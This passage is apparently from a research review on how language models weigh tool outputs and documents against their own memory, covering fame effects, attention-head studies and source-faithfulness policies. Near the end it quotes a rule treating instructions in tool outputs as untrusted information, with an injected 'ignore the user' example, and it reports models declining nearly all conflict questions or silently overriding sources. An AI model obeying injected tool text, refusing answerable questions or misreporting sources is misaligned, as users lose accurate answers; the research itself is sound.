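These 2024 models rarely overrode a correct document but often accepted a false one. At the same size of error, Claude Opus accepted false values about 30 percent less often than GPT-4o. As the odds illustration suggests, models may accept extreme values less often than moderate ones because they give extreme values a lower probability before reading the document, and so need stronger evidence to accept them. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly found that models followed less plausible passages less often on tasks that called for their own knowledge.

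For three of the models, Wu and colleagues could also measure confidence, using the average probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer. The more confident a model was in that answer, the less often it accepted the document's value. For each 10-point rise in confidence, acceptance fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

A model's confidence is a poor proxy for an entity's fame, because a model can be confident about something it never learned. Llama-3 answered 22.8 percent of the questions correctly from memory, but its average confidence was 73.2 percent. GPT-4o answered 46.7 percent correctly, with an average confidence of 67.5 percent.

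Wu and colleagues used confidence to choose between the model's closed-book answer and its answer based on the document. They ranked each answer's confidence against other answers of the same type, then chose the answer with the higher rank. With this method, GPT-4o followed wrong documents less often and its accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but it kept a wrong remembered answer over a correct document four times as often.

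Models also seldom override unedited documents. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) selected questions that a model answered wrongly without a document, then gave it a real document containing the right answer. Across six data sets, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their wrong answers in 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases.

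Mixtral may be more likely to keep a remembered answer on familiar subjects, even when that answer is wrong. It kept its wrong answers most often on the trivia sets TriviaQA (6.2 percent) and SearchQA (3.4 percent). Its remembered answers were also most often right on these sets, where only about 15 percent of the questions were left after Kortukov and colleagues removed those without a conflict. On SQuAD, where 57 percent were left, it kept its wrong answers 0.1 percent of the time.

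Another possible explanation is that documents in the trivia sets contained the model's wrong answer more often. Kortukov and colleagues found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer also appeared somewhere in the document. In rotated tables, Paris still appears in another country's row, which may also make the model more likely to give it for France.

### The fame of the replacement

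In their popularity experiment, Longpre and colleagues varied the fame of the false answer instead of the fame of the entity in the question. For questions whose answer was a person, they replaced that person in the passage with others from five levels of Wikipedia page views. For example, the film star John Wayne could replace Saint Peter in a passage about the gates of heaven.

The more popular the replacement, the more often the T5 model gave it as the answer. With less popular replacements, the model more often gave the original person or someone else. This fits the odds illustration, in which the model accepts an edited value more easily if that value starts with a higher probability. But the pattern was clear only when the original answer had appeared in the model's training questions.

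A 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick suggests the opposite. They gave models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, models gave the remembered capital more often when the country was frequent in the training text, as the fame account predicts, but also when the false city was frequent. One possible reason is that a famous city is strongly associated with its own country, while a film star has no such association with another set of gates. Text about London so often calls it the capital of the United Kingdom that a model may have more evidence against London being the capital of Poland than against a less famous capital, such as Funafuti.

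Designers of edited tables therefore need to measure the fame of both the original value and its replacement. If a table lists Madrid as the capital of France and gives Tuvalu the capital of another small island, a difference in how often the model overrides the two entries could come from either the countries or the replacements.

### Facts that change or are in dispute

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked in *DYNAMICQA* whether it matters how consistently the training text states a fact. The text may name several managers for the same club, for example, each correct at a different time. They compared three kinds of fact: 2,500 that nobody had edited in Wikidata, 2,495 with more than one edit, and 694 from disputed Wikipedia articles in which editors kept reversing each other's changes. Each question came with a passage supporting one answer and an altered version supporting another.

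They then measured how often a passage persuaded a model to change its answer to the one in the passage.

| Model | Unchanging facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

Unchanging facts were the easiest to overwrite in all three models. This counts against a simple explanation based on fame, because consistently repeated facts should be the hardest to overwrite. The number of edits also predicted persuasion better than page views did. For Llama-2, the correlation between edits and the persuasion score on changing facts was −0.27.

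The correlation with page views was weakly positive (0.101), so passages about popular subjects changed the model's answers slightly more. In a regression with several factors, popularity had a small negative effect instead. The regression explained only about 14 percent of the variation, so neither property strongly predicts the result for an individual fact.

Three details weaken the challenge to the fame account. Without a passage, the models answered only 7 to 13 percent of the unchanging and changing questions correctly, so when a passage did persuade a model, it usually wasn't replacing a correct memory. Most of the facts were also obscure. Marjanović and colleagues found that, before reading the passage, the models gave its answer a lower probability for changing and disputed facts than for unchanging ones. By the odds formula, a lower starting probability for the passage's answer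 makes a model less likely to switch to it, even if the model's original answer also had a low probability.

The three models are also small and old. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) restates the 2024 experiment's conclusion that changeability outperforms popularity, but does not test it again.

### Tests on newer models

Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of fame on five more recent models and got different results from two ways of asking the same questions. In one, the model read a sentence with a false answer, such as a wrong director for a film, and then the question. In the other, the model first answered the question on its own. It then received a message with the false sentence, a statement that this new source disagreed, and the same question again. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer in the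 bottom and top thirds of questions by page views.

| Model | False sentence alone: obscure → famous | After the model's own answer: obscure → famous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% → 98.7% | 95.3% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 84.6% → 53.8% |

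When the false sentence appeared alone, fame made little difference except for Llama. The odds illustration predicts a small difference if the sentence has a very strong influence. When the conversation also included the model's own answer, fame mattered for every model except Gemini, whose small difference disappeared under some ways of counting evasive answers. For Claude, each tenfold increase in page views cut the odds of accepting the false answer by about 60 percent.

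In the commercial models, the effect of fame depended on whether the earlier answer was part of the conversation. When Jeripity Venkata only told them "You said", followed by their answer, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini accepted the false sentence in 94 to 98 percent of cases, and fame had little effect. An instruction to answer from memory restored the effect, with Claude accepting the false answer for 11.8 percent of the obscure questions and none of the famous ones.

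These differences may arise partly because models tend to have learned more about famous subjects. The five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly on their own, and the analysis of page views didn't control for whether they had answered correctly. In the "You said" version, Llama accepted the false sentence for 83.0 percent of the questions it had answered wrongly and 56.6 percent of those it had answered correctly. Some false answers were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and a model may detect this more easily when it has learned more about the subject.

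Jeripity Venkata also tested Marjanović and colleagues' claim about changing facts and found no relationship between the number of Wikidata edits and resistance to the false answer. This doesn't refute the claim, because the edit counts covered everything about an entity instead of the one fact in question, and most questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film or wrote a book.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models and 218 countries. Seventeen of the models, including most of the Pythia and Ministral models, gave the remembered capital clearly more often for countries with frequent names. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this effect.

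Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models may have been trained on so much text that they learned even rare countries well, or that word frequency may be a poor guide to their training data. Their results point to a simpler explanation. With the standard wording of the question, both models almost never favored the remembered capital, which leaves little room for a difference between famous and obscure countries. The "Of course" wording had the opposite effect, so the test would need a wording between the two.

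*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used input closer to a database. It gave models facts as triples (an entity, a property and a value) and asked them to write text from the data. The facts were about local Czech and Slovak subjects, which models are less likely to have memorized. On a scale of 1 to 5, the main judge model rated texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true data. Another judge model found a difference three to four times as large. If fame makes entities harder to overwrite, the effect should be small for obscure subjects like these. But the study had no famous subjects for comparison, so the small effect could also mean that models copy data reliably whatever its subject.

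### From passages to tools

The case for a fame effect in tool use rests on these studies of text. Wang and Liu's football tables and Soni's tool tasks both use facts that models are likely to remember, but neither compares famous entities with obscure ones. Models ignored tool results at a high rate in Soni's finance tasks, but this doesn't establish a fame effect, because finance differs from the other subjects in more than how famous its entities are.

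Tool calls could weaken or strengthen the effect of fame. Some of the models that Varlamov and colleagues tested gave more weight to tool returns than to passages. This works like a larger factor in the odds illustration and may hide the effect. But a model that reasons before calling a tool may write down its own answer first, as the search agents in *LiveBrowseComp* often did with key information. That answer is then in the input next to the returned value, much as in Jeripity Venkata's version with the model's earlier answer.

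If the effect does carry over, an assistant would be most likely to override the table on a famous entity such as France, and most likely to pass on an error about a little-known supplier. Passing on errors may be the larger problem for a company, since most of its rows probably concern customers, products and suppliers that the model has never read about. The model has no remembered values for those rows, so it can't override them from memory or use memory to check them.

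### The missing experiment

A direct test would first measure what the model can recall about each entity in a table, then make the same kind of edit to the rows for famous and obscure ones. *MemoReason* (2026) uses a related design for documents. It replaces familiar entities but keeps the document's structure, the question and the reasoning steps fixed. It also adjusts details that depend on the entity, such as a person's age and nationality. A version for tools would do the same with database rows.

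The test needs to separate fame from knowledge, which usually go together. A tester could do this by choosing rows of four kinds:

| | Famous entity | Obscure entity |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the value | France's capital | Tuvalu's capital |
| The model doesn't know the value | A star player's exact height | A reserve player's exact height |

The examples are only likely cases, so the tester would have to check them for each model by asking every question closed-book, perhaps 20 times. If the model names both capitals every time but overrides the table more often for France, the number of correct answers doesn't capture the full effect of repetition in training. If it overrides the table equally often for both countries, knowing the fact may matter more than the country's fame.

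Open models allow a more exact test, because the tester can read off the probability of the original value, p_o, and of the edited value, p_e, before the model sees the row. In the odds illustration,

log odds of edited to original after reading = log (p_e / p_o) + log (factor)

If this is right and the factor is the same for every row, fame should not help predict overriding once the tester knows p_e and p_o. If the model still overrides famous rows more often than other rows with the same p_e and p_o, it must be giving the table less weight when the entity is famous.

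The tester should give the model each row both as a pasted table and as a tool return, and record whether the model wrote down an answer before it called the tool. To measure the opposite failure, the test could include rows where the tool is right and the model's memory is wrong, along with the edited rows where the tool is wrong.

The number of rows needed to test whether fame matters depends on how common overriding is. By a standard calculation, if a model overrides 15 percent of famous rows and 5 percent of obscure ones, the tester needs about 140 rows of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 5 and 2 percent, which is closer to what Soni found for most models, the tester needs nearly 600 of each. ContraTable has only 61 pairs of single-table lookups, so even if Wang and Liu sorted their questions by fame, they would probably miss a difference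 of this size.

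## What happens inside the model

A model that has read a row listing Madrid as the capital of France has two candidates for its next token, Madrid and Paris. In models with public weights, researchers can track both candidates' scores from layer to layer, then change one component and see whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use short statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" instead of tables.

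### Two values for one next token

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads let a position in the text take in information from earlier positions, each head giving some of them more weight than others. Its feed-forward layer processes each position separately, and much of what the model learned about the world seems to be in the weights of these layers. Both parts add their results to the vector:

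new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token it could write next. The outputs of the model's components add up in this vector, so some components can raise the score of Madrid while others raise the score of Paris.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tracked the remembered value and the conflicting value from the prompt through the layers of GPT-2 small. It used 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", all based on facts the model could complete correctly. The study compared the two values at each layer using the logit lens, which converts vectors from before the last layer into token scores.

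In the early layers, the remembered value (Apple in this example) scored highest at the subject, "iPhone". The first feed-forward layer raised its average score there from 0.9 to 1.93. The false value scored highest at its own position in the false statement. Attention heads then moved most of the information about both values to the final position, where their scores rose from below 1 to around 15. The false value overtook the remembered one after the fifth of the 12 layers and finished with the higher score in 96 percent of the prompts. The word "Redefine" may have helped, since it is an instruction to accept the false statement.

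In the France example, attention would copy Madrid from the returned row, while the name France would prompt the model to recall Paris. But attention also takes part in recall. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head that passes a country's name to the final position and can map some countries to their capitals by itself. Ortu and colleagues found that the most active heads all attended to the false value, including those that favored the remembered one. The heads that favored the remembered value mainly lowered the false value's score and did little to raise the true value's score. A model may therefore write Paris partly because some of its heads have suppressed Madrid.

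The competition seems to be settled late, since the scores of the true and false capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the layers in the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. Their results also suggest that copying involves more than repeating the latest city in the text. Pythia-2.8B favored the false capital in 92.5 percent of cases when a passage about plant cells stood between the false statement and the question, but in 40.7 percent when the passage came first and the false statement was right before the question. Such a passage had the opposite effect on some models outside the Pythia family.

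### Changing a single head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for attention heads that favor one capital over the other. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, they calculated how much its output added to the scores of the remembered and false capitals. They then multiplied the output of one "memory head" by −0.7, which reversed its effect. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of answers with the false capital rose from 26 to 86.2 percent, and the share with the remembered one fell from 43 to 4 percent.

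Making the model recall more was harder. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the same head, the share of answers that gave the remembered capital rose only from 43 to 50 percent. They suggest that changing attention may not be enough, because feed-forward layers hold much of the knowledge.

Reversing the head also removed the effect of a country's fame, so the model followed the false statement about equally often for countries that were common and rare in its training text. At least in this model, much of the resistance to false statements about famous countries seems to depend on one head.

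But the head mostly promotes geographic words, so it doesn't act as a general switch between memory and text. When Yu and colleagues made the same change for a broader set of facts, such as which company developed a product, both remembered and false answers became less common, and the model more often gave some other answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirms that strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how often a model gives the true or the false value.

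### Tracing answers that ignore the text

In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) compared answers that followed a false passage with answers that didn't. They built a data set, Fakepedia, from facts that GPT2-XL could complete correctly. A language model wrote a passage supporting each false version of a fact, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Their method, a form of causal tracing, runs the model three times. Suppose that it reads the passage and still answers Paris:

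1. In the clean run, the researchers record the model's internal states and the probability of Paris, say 0.8.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" with special tokens that carry no meaning. The probability of Paris falls to, say, 0.1.
3. In the restored run, they keep the corrupted text but put back some of the recorded states. If the probability recovers to 0.45, those states account for (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or half, of the drop.

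Monea and colleagues corrupted the subject's name in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, then restored the models' internal states one token at a time, across all layers. When a model ignored the passage, restoring the feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect. When it followed the passage, no single component stood out. This fits the idea that recall begins at the subject's name. But because they corrupted only that name, the method may detect recall more easily than copying from the rest of the passage.

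The difference was large enough for a classifier to identify whether GPT2-XL's answer followed the passage. Using 18 measurements from the tracing, the classifier was right in 92.8 percent of test cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The feed-forward outputs at the end of the subject's name were the most useful measurement. Monea and colleagues caution that the classifier may not work as well on other kinds of text.

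### Heads that serve both memory and text

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that removing the same attention head can favor the prompt in one case and the model's memory in another, so heads don't divide neatly into those that only copy and those that only recall. They asked the model Gemma about a capital with no false information, after one false sentence, and after a coherent false passage, and removed parts of the model by setting their outputs to zero.

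Removing almost any part of the model made the remembered capital less likely when there was no false information, but more likely with the false passage. The results for the single false sentence were mixed. Among the model's 26 layers, only six attention modules (all the heads of a layer together) and one feed-forward layer made the remembered capital more likely in all three cases when removed.

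Individual heads also changed roles. Li and colleagues picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after one false sentence. After a false passage, removing either of two of these heads lowered that probability instead. Removing one of them raised the probability by 0.13 after the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the passage.

They explain this with a small theoretical model in which one head has learned both to copy a word from the text and to recall a fact. It gives the remembered answer if

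exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

In the France example, C₁ measures how strongly the head attends to Madrid in the row, and C₂ how strongly it attends to the name France. C₃ measures how strongly the head promotes a word it copies, and C₄ how strongly it promotes the capital it associates with France. If C₃ and C₄ are equal, the head favors Madrid when C₁ is larger than C₂, and Paris when C₂ is larger. More training on France and Paris could increase C₄, and the head would then have to attend more strongly to Madrid to favor it. Li and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified version of the model. Real models have many heads in many layers, and what a head does depends on the output of earlier layers.

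These results are evidence against heads having cleanly separate roles. They are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who used only one kind of false statement and found that the memory head they identified didn't work the same way on other facts.

### Following a question across two tables

The model should be less likely to follow the tables over its memory when a question joins two of them. An example is the earlier question about the capital of Kylian Mbappé's country of citizenship, where the correct answer from the edited tables is Madrid.

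If the model writes out its reasoning after finding France in the player table, it may write "Mbappé's citizenship country is France, and the capital of France is". In ordinary text, Paris nearly always follows these words. To answer Madrid, the model has to go back to the country table. Jeripity Venkata, drawing on earlier research, names two faults that could lead it to answer Paris instead: attention heads may fail to retain the copied text as the model writes, and feed-forward layers may add too much stored knowledge.

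If the model answers directly, it has to identify France internally and then find France's row in the layers that remain. Earlier research, cited in the study of two-step questions described below, found that models tend to answer such questions correctly when they identify the intermediate entity in early layers. If a model identifies France late, it may still be able to recall Paris but have too few layers left to find the row.

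A simple lookup also mentions France, so the name can make the model recall Paris there too, but the user's question points directly to France's row. In the join, the model itself produces the name "France", possibly after it has finished with the tables.

If the tester edits both tables, memory can intrude twice. Suppose that the player table now gives Mbappé Italian citizenship and the country table is the rotated one from the earlier example. Each combination of table and memory then leads to a different answer:

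| Citizenship country | Capital | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Table: Italy | Table | Berlin |
| Table: Italy | Memory | Rome |
| Memory: France | Table | Madrid |
| Memory: France | Memory | Paris |

The answer can therefore indicate where memory intruded, although misreading a row could also produce any of these cities.

### Combining a false premise with remembered facts

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested models on two-step questions in which the model had to accept one false statement and supply the other step from memory. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking yes/no questions about causes, with four kinds of premise.

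| Premise | Example | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90 to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60 to 75% |
| Contradicts memory | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Close to 50% |
| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

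When the premise contradicted what the models had learned, they did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is limited evidence that memory overrode the premise, because the models could have been guessing, or following memory in some cases and the premise in others. The standard prompt also invited them to "extrapolate beyond the given context". A table join differs from this task because the model shouldn't need its memory for either step.

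Yamin and colleagues suspect that commercial models are reluctant to accept false premises because they are trained to be factually accurate. To remove this influence, they trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. Once these models could combine two facts to answer new questions, the researchers trained them further on questions with a false premise. The premise changed either the first or second step of the reasoning, or was irrelevant.

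These models soon failed in the opposite way. They learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, which is right when the premise changes the second step but wrong when the premise is irrelevant. They never did well on irrelevant premises, even though the further training included equal numbers of all three types. In the France example, a model like this would report whatever value the tool returned, even if it answered a different question. This failure can be avoided, since accuracy approached 100 percent on all three types when Yamin and colleagues included such questions in the original training.

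### Whether difficulty alone explains the failures

Joins are also harder than lookups when nothing in the tables is false, so perhaps they simply produce more errors of every kind. Suppose that a model misreads a share e of the steps in either version of a table, and that in the edited version memory replaces a share r of the values it reads correctly. If the rates are the same for every step and the tester has edited every value, then

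gap for a lookup = (1 − e) × r

gap for a join = (1 − e)² × [1 − (1 − r)²]

The second gap is (1 − e)(2 − r) times the first, so an extra step can at most double the gap. In ContraTable, Qwen3.5-9B's gap was about twelve times as large for joins as for lookups. The lookup gap is a difference of only one question, but an increase this large is still hard to explain by an extra step if the rates stay the same. Either the model replaces table values with remembered ones more often in a join, or it loses its place more often and fills in the missing value from memory.

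Fakepedia provides better evidence that memory is involved. In its harder version, the model has to infer the false fact from the passage in two steps. The models chose between the false answer and the true one, so a model that was guessing would choose the passage's answer about half the time. When told to rely on the passage, three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo chose its answer in 50 to 61 percent of cases if it stated the fact directly, but in only 7 to 10 percent if they had to infer it. Difficulty alone wouldn't push the rate so far below chance. Eight of the nine models chose the passage's answer less often in the two-step version, although Llama2-13B fell only from 84 to 82 percent. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 28 to 50 percent.

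Even these results don't show that the models had worked out the passage's answer before they gave the remembered one. They may have failed to make the inference and answered from memory instead.

A newer test can't separate the two explanations either. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) replaced real names with fictional ones in the passages behind multi-step questions. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 59.08 to 50.86 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 34.96 to 24.77 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding misleading passages lowered Qwen's score by another 5.47 points. With those passages included, Qwen scored 22.80 percent on two-step questions and 12.84 percent on four-step ones, but the longer questions also came with more misleading passages. Yun and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers gave the original value.

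The logit lens could help settle the question for open models. If Madrid is the top prediction in the middle layers of a join question and Paris replaces it in later layers, the model probably found the table's value and then overrode it. If Madrid's probability stays low throughout, the model probably never found the value. The method can mislead, especially in early layers, so a tester should also change the relevant attention heads and see whether the answer changes.

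### From small models to assistants with tools

The studies that looked inside models used open models, most of them small. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, and the largest model that Fouilhé and colleagues examined has 32 billion. Commercial assistants may resolve conflicts differently, especially if they write out long reasoning before answering.

The facts were also simple. Ortu and colleagues used only values that fit in one token, and Monea and colleagues judged longer answers by their first token. A stadium's name can take several tokens, so a model might copy the first token from the table and finish the name from memory.

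None of these studies traced a value from a real tool call. Fouilhé and colleagues left out the usual chat markers to compare all their models on the same text. Varlamov and colleagues found that labeling a value as a tool return can change how often a model repeats it. Since some attention heads reverse their effect when the false text is a passage rather than a sentence, the heads that matter for tool returns may also differ.

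## What a source-faithful model does

Whether "Madrid" is a good answer depends on the question. If the employee asks which capital the company's table lists for France, the answer is Madrid, even though the table is wrong. If they ask what the capital of France is, the answer is Paris, whatever the table contains.

In ContraTable, Wang and Liu ask what a table lists, whereas in MemToC, Varlamov and colleagues ask about the world and tell the model to use the tool's output "together with your judgment". If the tool returns Madrid as France's capital and the model answers Paris, it can therefore fail ContraTable and pass MemToC, and both verdicts can be right. In practice, an employee who types "France's capital?" into an assistant connected to the company's database could be asking about either the database or the world.

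### Five requirements a tester can check

A source-faithful model reports what the source says as what the source says. For the France example, this leads to five requirements.

| Requirement | A failure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Report the source's value | "Paris" | Compare the answer with the saved tool return |
| Attribute the value | "The capital of France is Madrid" | Check that the answer names the table |
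| Carry the value unchanged through later steps | "The table lists Madrid, which has five letters" | Ask for results that differ between the two values, and read the later tool calls |
| Add nothing the source lacks | "Madrid, as of March 2026" | Trace each detail back to the return |
| Disclose a suspected error instead of silently correcting it | "The table lists Madrid", from a model that knows better | Edit values the model knows closed-book, and look for a warning |

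Failures to carry a value forward are easy to miss. Suppose the assistant reports Madrid as the capital, matching the table, but then passes Paris to the tool when it searches for flights to the capital. The flights won't match the table, and a tester would have to read the arguments of the second call to notice.

A model must disclose a suspected error, and it can do so without breaking the ban on additions by making clear which facts come from the table. In "The table lists Madrid, but this may be an error, since the capital of France is Paris", the model mentions Paris, which isn't in France's row, but doesn't present it as the table's content.

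A model could satisfy the disclosure requirement by warning about everything, so the tester also needs rows with true values. When few rows are wrong, even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the useful warnings. Suppose 10 of 10,000 rows are wrong, and a model flags 90 percent of the wrong rows and 2 percent of the right ones. It gives 9 useful warnings and about 200 false ones, and employees will soon stop reading the warnings.

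Programs are also poor at recognizing when a response acknowledges a conflict. On an earlier version of MemToC, human annotators found 11 responses that did. A program that searched for set phrases found two of them. A language model found eight, but only 38 percent of the responses it flagged were real acknowledgments. For now, people have to read at least a sample of the responses.

### Defer, arbitrate or report the conflict

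Researchers disagree about what a model should do when it notices that a source contradicts its memory.

Wang and Liu want the model to defer to the table, because in database applications the tables "should be the source of truth". The best argument is that a database has an owner, who decides what goes into it and can correct it. The model rarely has enough information to tell why a value looks odd, since a hypothetical value, a private one and a typing error can look identical in a cell. Deferring also makes the model predictable. A query in SQL, the standard language for databases, returns Madrid every time, and Wang and Liu note that counterfactual edits don't affect SQL execution. If a model that reads the table directly also defers, the employee gets the same answer either way, and the error stays visible to anyone who might fix it.

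MemToC assumes instead that the model should arbitrate, meaning that it should work out which source is correct. People who ask about the world want the truth, and no fixed preference for one source can always provide it. The odds can guide the choice. Let t be the probability that the tool's value is right and m the probability that the remembered one is. If their errors are independent, then whenever the two disagree,

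odds that the tool is right rather than memory = t(1 − m) / [m(1 − t)]

If the tool is right 95 percent of the time and memory is right 80 percent of the time, the odds favor the tool by 4.75 to 1 when the two disagree. For a fact like the capital of France, where memory might be right 99 percent of the time, the odds favor memory by about 5 to 1. A good arbitrator would therefore follow the tool on most facts and keep its own answer on the few it knows very well.

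The model has to estimate t and m, which is difficult. Its confidence is a poor guide, since the models Wu and colleagues tested were often far more confident than accurate.

In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) recommend a third option, in which the model tells users about the conflict, cites the sources and lets them decide. They worry that users who know little about a subject will never learn that there was another answer. Their data set, WhoQA, has 5,152 questions about entities that share a name. George Washington, for example, is the name of an American president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist, so a user who is told only about the president may not learn about the other two.

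The 11 models that Pham and colleagues tested answered 91.8 to 98.2 percent of questions correctly when given one passage at a time. When a model got all the passages at once and had to give every answer, accuracy ranged from 9.9 percent for one Qwen1.5 model to 83.8 percent for Llama 3 70B. Telling models about the conflict and showing them examples usually helped, and GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent.

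Two of MemToC's annotators chose the best action for an assistant in 100 conflict scenarios, without seeing which source was right. They generally preferred an answer that stated the disagreement to one that followed one source without mentioning the other. When both sources were wrong, they preferred an explicit statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.785, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the benchmark's core human labels come from two annotators who are also authors of the paper, so these preferences are weak evidence of what ordinary users want.

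The case for reporting a conflict is weaker when one of the sources is the model's memory. In WhoQA, the conflicting passages can all be true, and the user can open each one. An employee can check France's row in the table, but not where the model learned about Paris.

When a model reports a conflict, it can also fail to answer the question. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 responses per model to questions on which the model had missed every answer. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99 percent of its responses, often asking which person the user meant. Varlamov and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to state any discrepancy and to answer "UNKNOWN" if it couldn't tell which side was right. The share of correct tool values it followed fell from 88 to 24 percent. Permission to answer "UNKNOWN" may have caused more of this drop than the request to state the discrepancy, which could be tested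 with a prompt that asked only for the discrepancy.

### Three cases

The following invented cases show where each policy works. In a simulation, an analyst changes France's standard VAT rate from 20 to 25 percent in a copy of a database, then asks for the tax on a €1,000 order. A stale database, last updated in 2024, still lists Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany, and an employee asks who the chancellor is. In a corrupted search, a user asks which animal first orbited the Earth, and the result names Albert II instead of Laika.

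| | Defer | Arbitrate | Report the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if simulation | €250 | €200 | €250, with a note that the real rate is 20 percent |
| Stale database | Scholz | The current chancellor, if the model has learned the name | Both names and where each comes from |
| Corrupted search result | Albert II | Laika, if the model trusts its memory | Both names and where each comes from |

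Deferring to the tool gives the analyst the right number but misleads the other two users, who want facts about the world. Naming the source limits the harm. When the model says "The database lists Scholz," the employee at least knows where the answer came from and can check it. If the tool's output includes the date of the last update, the model can mention that too.

Arbitration works best for the Laika question, because the answer never changes. For the chancellor, it depends on dates, because a model whose training ended before the last update might remember an earlier chancellor and find the same kind of disagreement with the database. In the simulation, arbitration ruins the result. An arbitrator could make an exception for hypothetical data, but a copied database may contain nothing to show that the new rate is deliberate.

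Reporting the conflict does no serious harm in any of the three cases, as long as someone reads the answer. If the analyst runs the simulation on 10,000 orders, one note about the VAT rate is enough. If the answer goes to a program that accepts only a single number, nobody can resolve the conflict at that point, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the model should use the table's value and log a warning, or stop.

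For questions about a company's own data, the best default seems to be for the model to give the table's value, attribute it to the table, and add a short warning if it has strong reason to doubt the value. For questions about the world, the model should lead with the answer it has the best reason to believe and also report what the tool returned.

### What OpenAI's published rules settle

A developer can remove much of the ambiguity by telling the model which question to answer. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, a model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safe completion (OpenAI, 2025). It should therefore normally follow an instruction to report only what the table lists.

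OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an underlying framework, the Chain of Command, that ranks instructions by authority. It also covers underspecified requests, where the model has to fill in details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. "France's capital?" is one such request. By that standard, an unresolved conflict matters more when the assistant is about to book a flight than when it is only writing a reply.

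The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes an early version of the rule on tool outputs. It says that the model should assume by default that tool outputs contain untrusted data, and must treat any instructions in them "as information rather than instructions". If a cell in the table said "ignore the user", the model should read it as text and continue with the task. Like OpenAI's ranking of roles, the rule doesn't settle whether the model should believe "Capital: Madrid", but calling the data untrusted fits the answer "The table lists Madrid" better than "The capital of France is Madrid".

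### The same facts in five tasks

To test whether models follow clear instructions, *Task Matters* kept the facts the same and changed what the models had to do with them.

The researchers started with questions that had two acceptable answers. They asked each model several times whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one and rejected the other. They then paired the question with three kinds of passage: one supporting the model's answer, one supporting the other acceptable answer, and one, which GPT-4o rewrote, supporting an implausible answer. For example, if a model accepted that boulders caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the second passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and the third to an alien dance party.

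The five tasks were:

- copying the sentence that answers the question
- answering only from the passage
- ignoring the passage and answering from memory
- combining the passage with memory, where both answers count as right
- answering from two contradictory passages, where both answers again count as right

The models' copying from a passage suffered little when the passage contradicted what they remembered. All five open models scored higher on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with them, by 2.8 to 19.9 points. The table shows their accuracy in percent when they had to rely on one source. Each cell lists the results for passages that agreed with the model, plausible contradictions, and implausible contradictions, in that order.

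| Model | Answer only from the passage | Answer only from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 / 28.5 / 38.2 | 62.6 / 18.4 / 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 / 48.9 / 55.1 | 55.7 / 11.9 / 31.2 |
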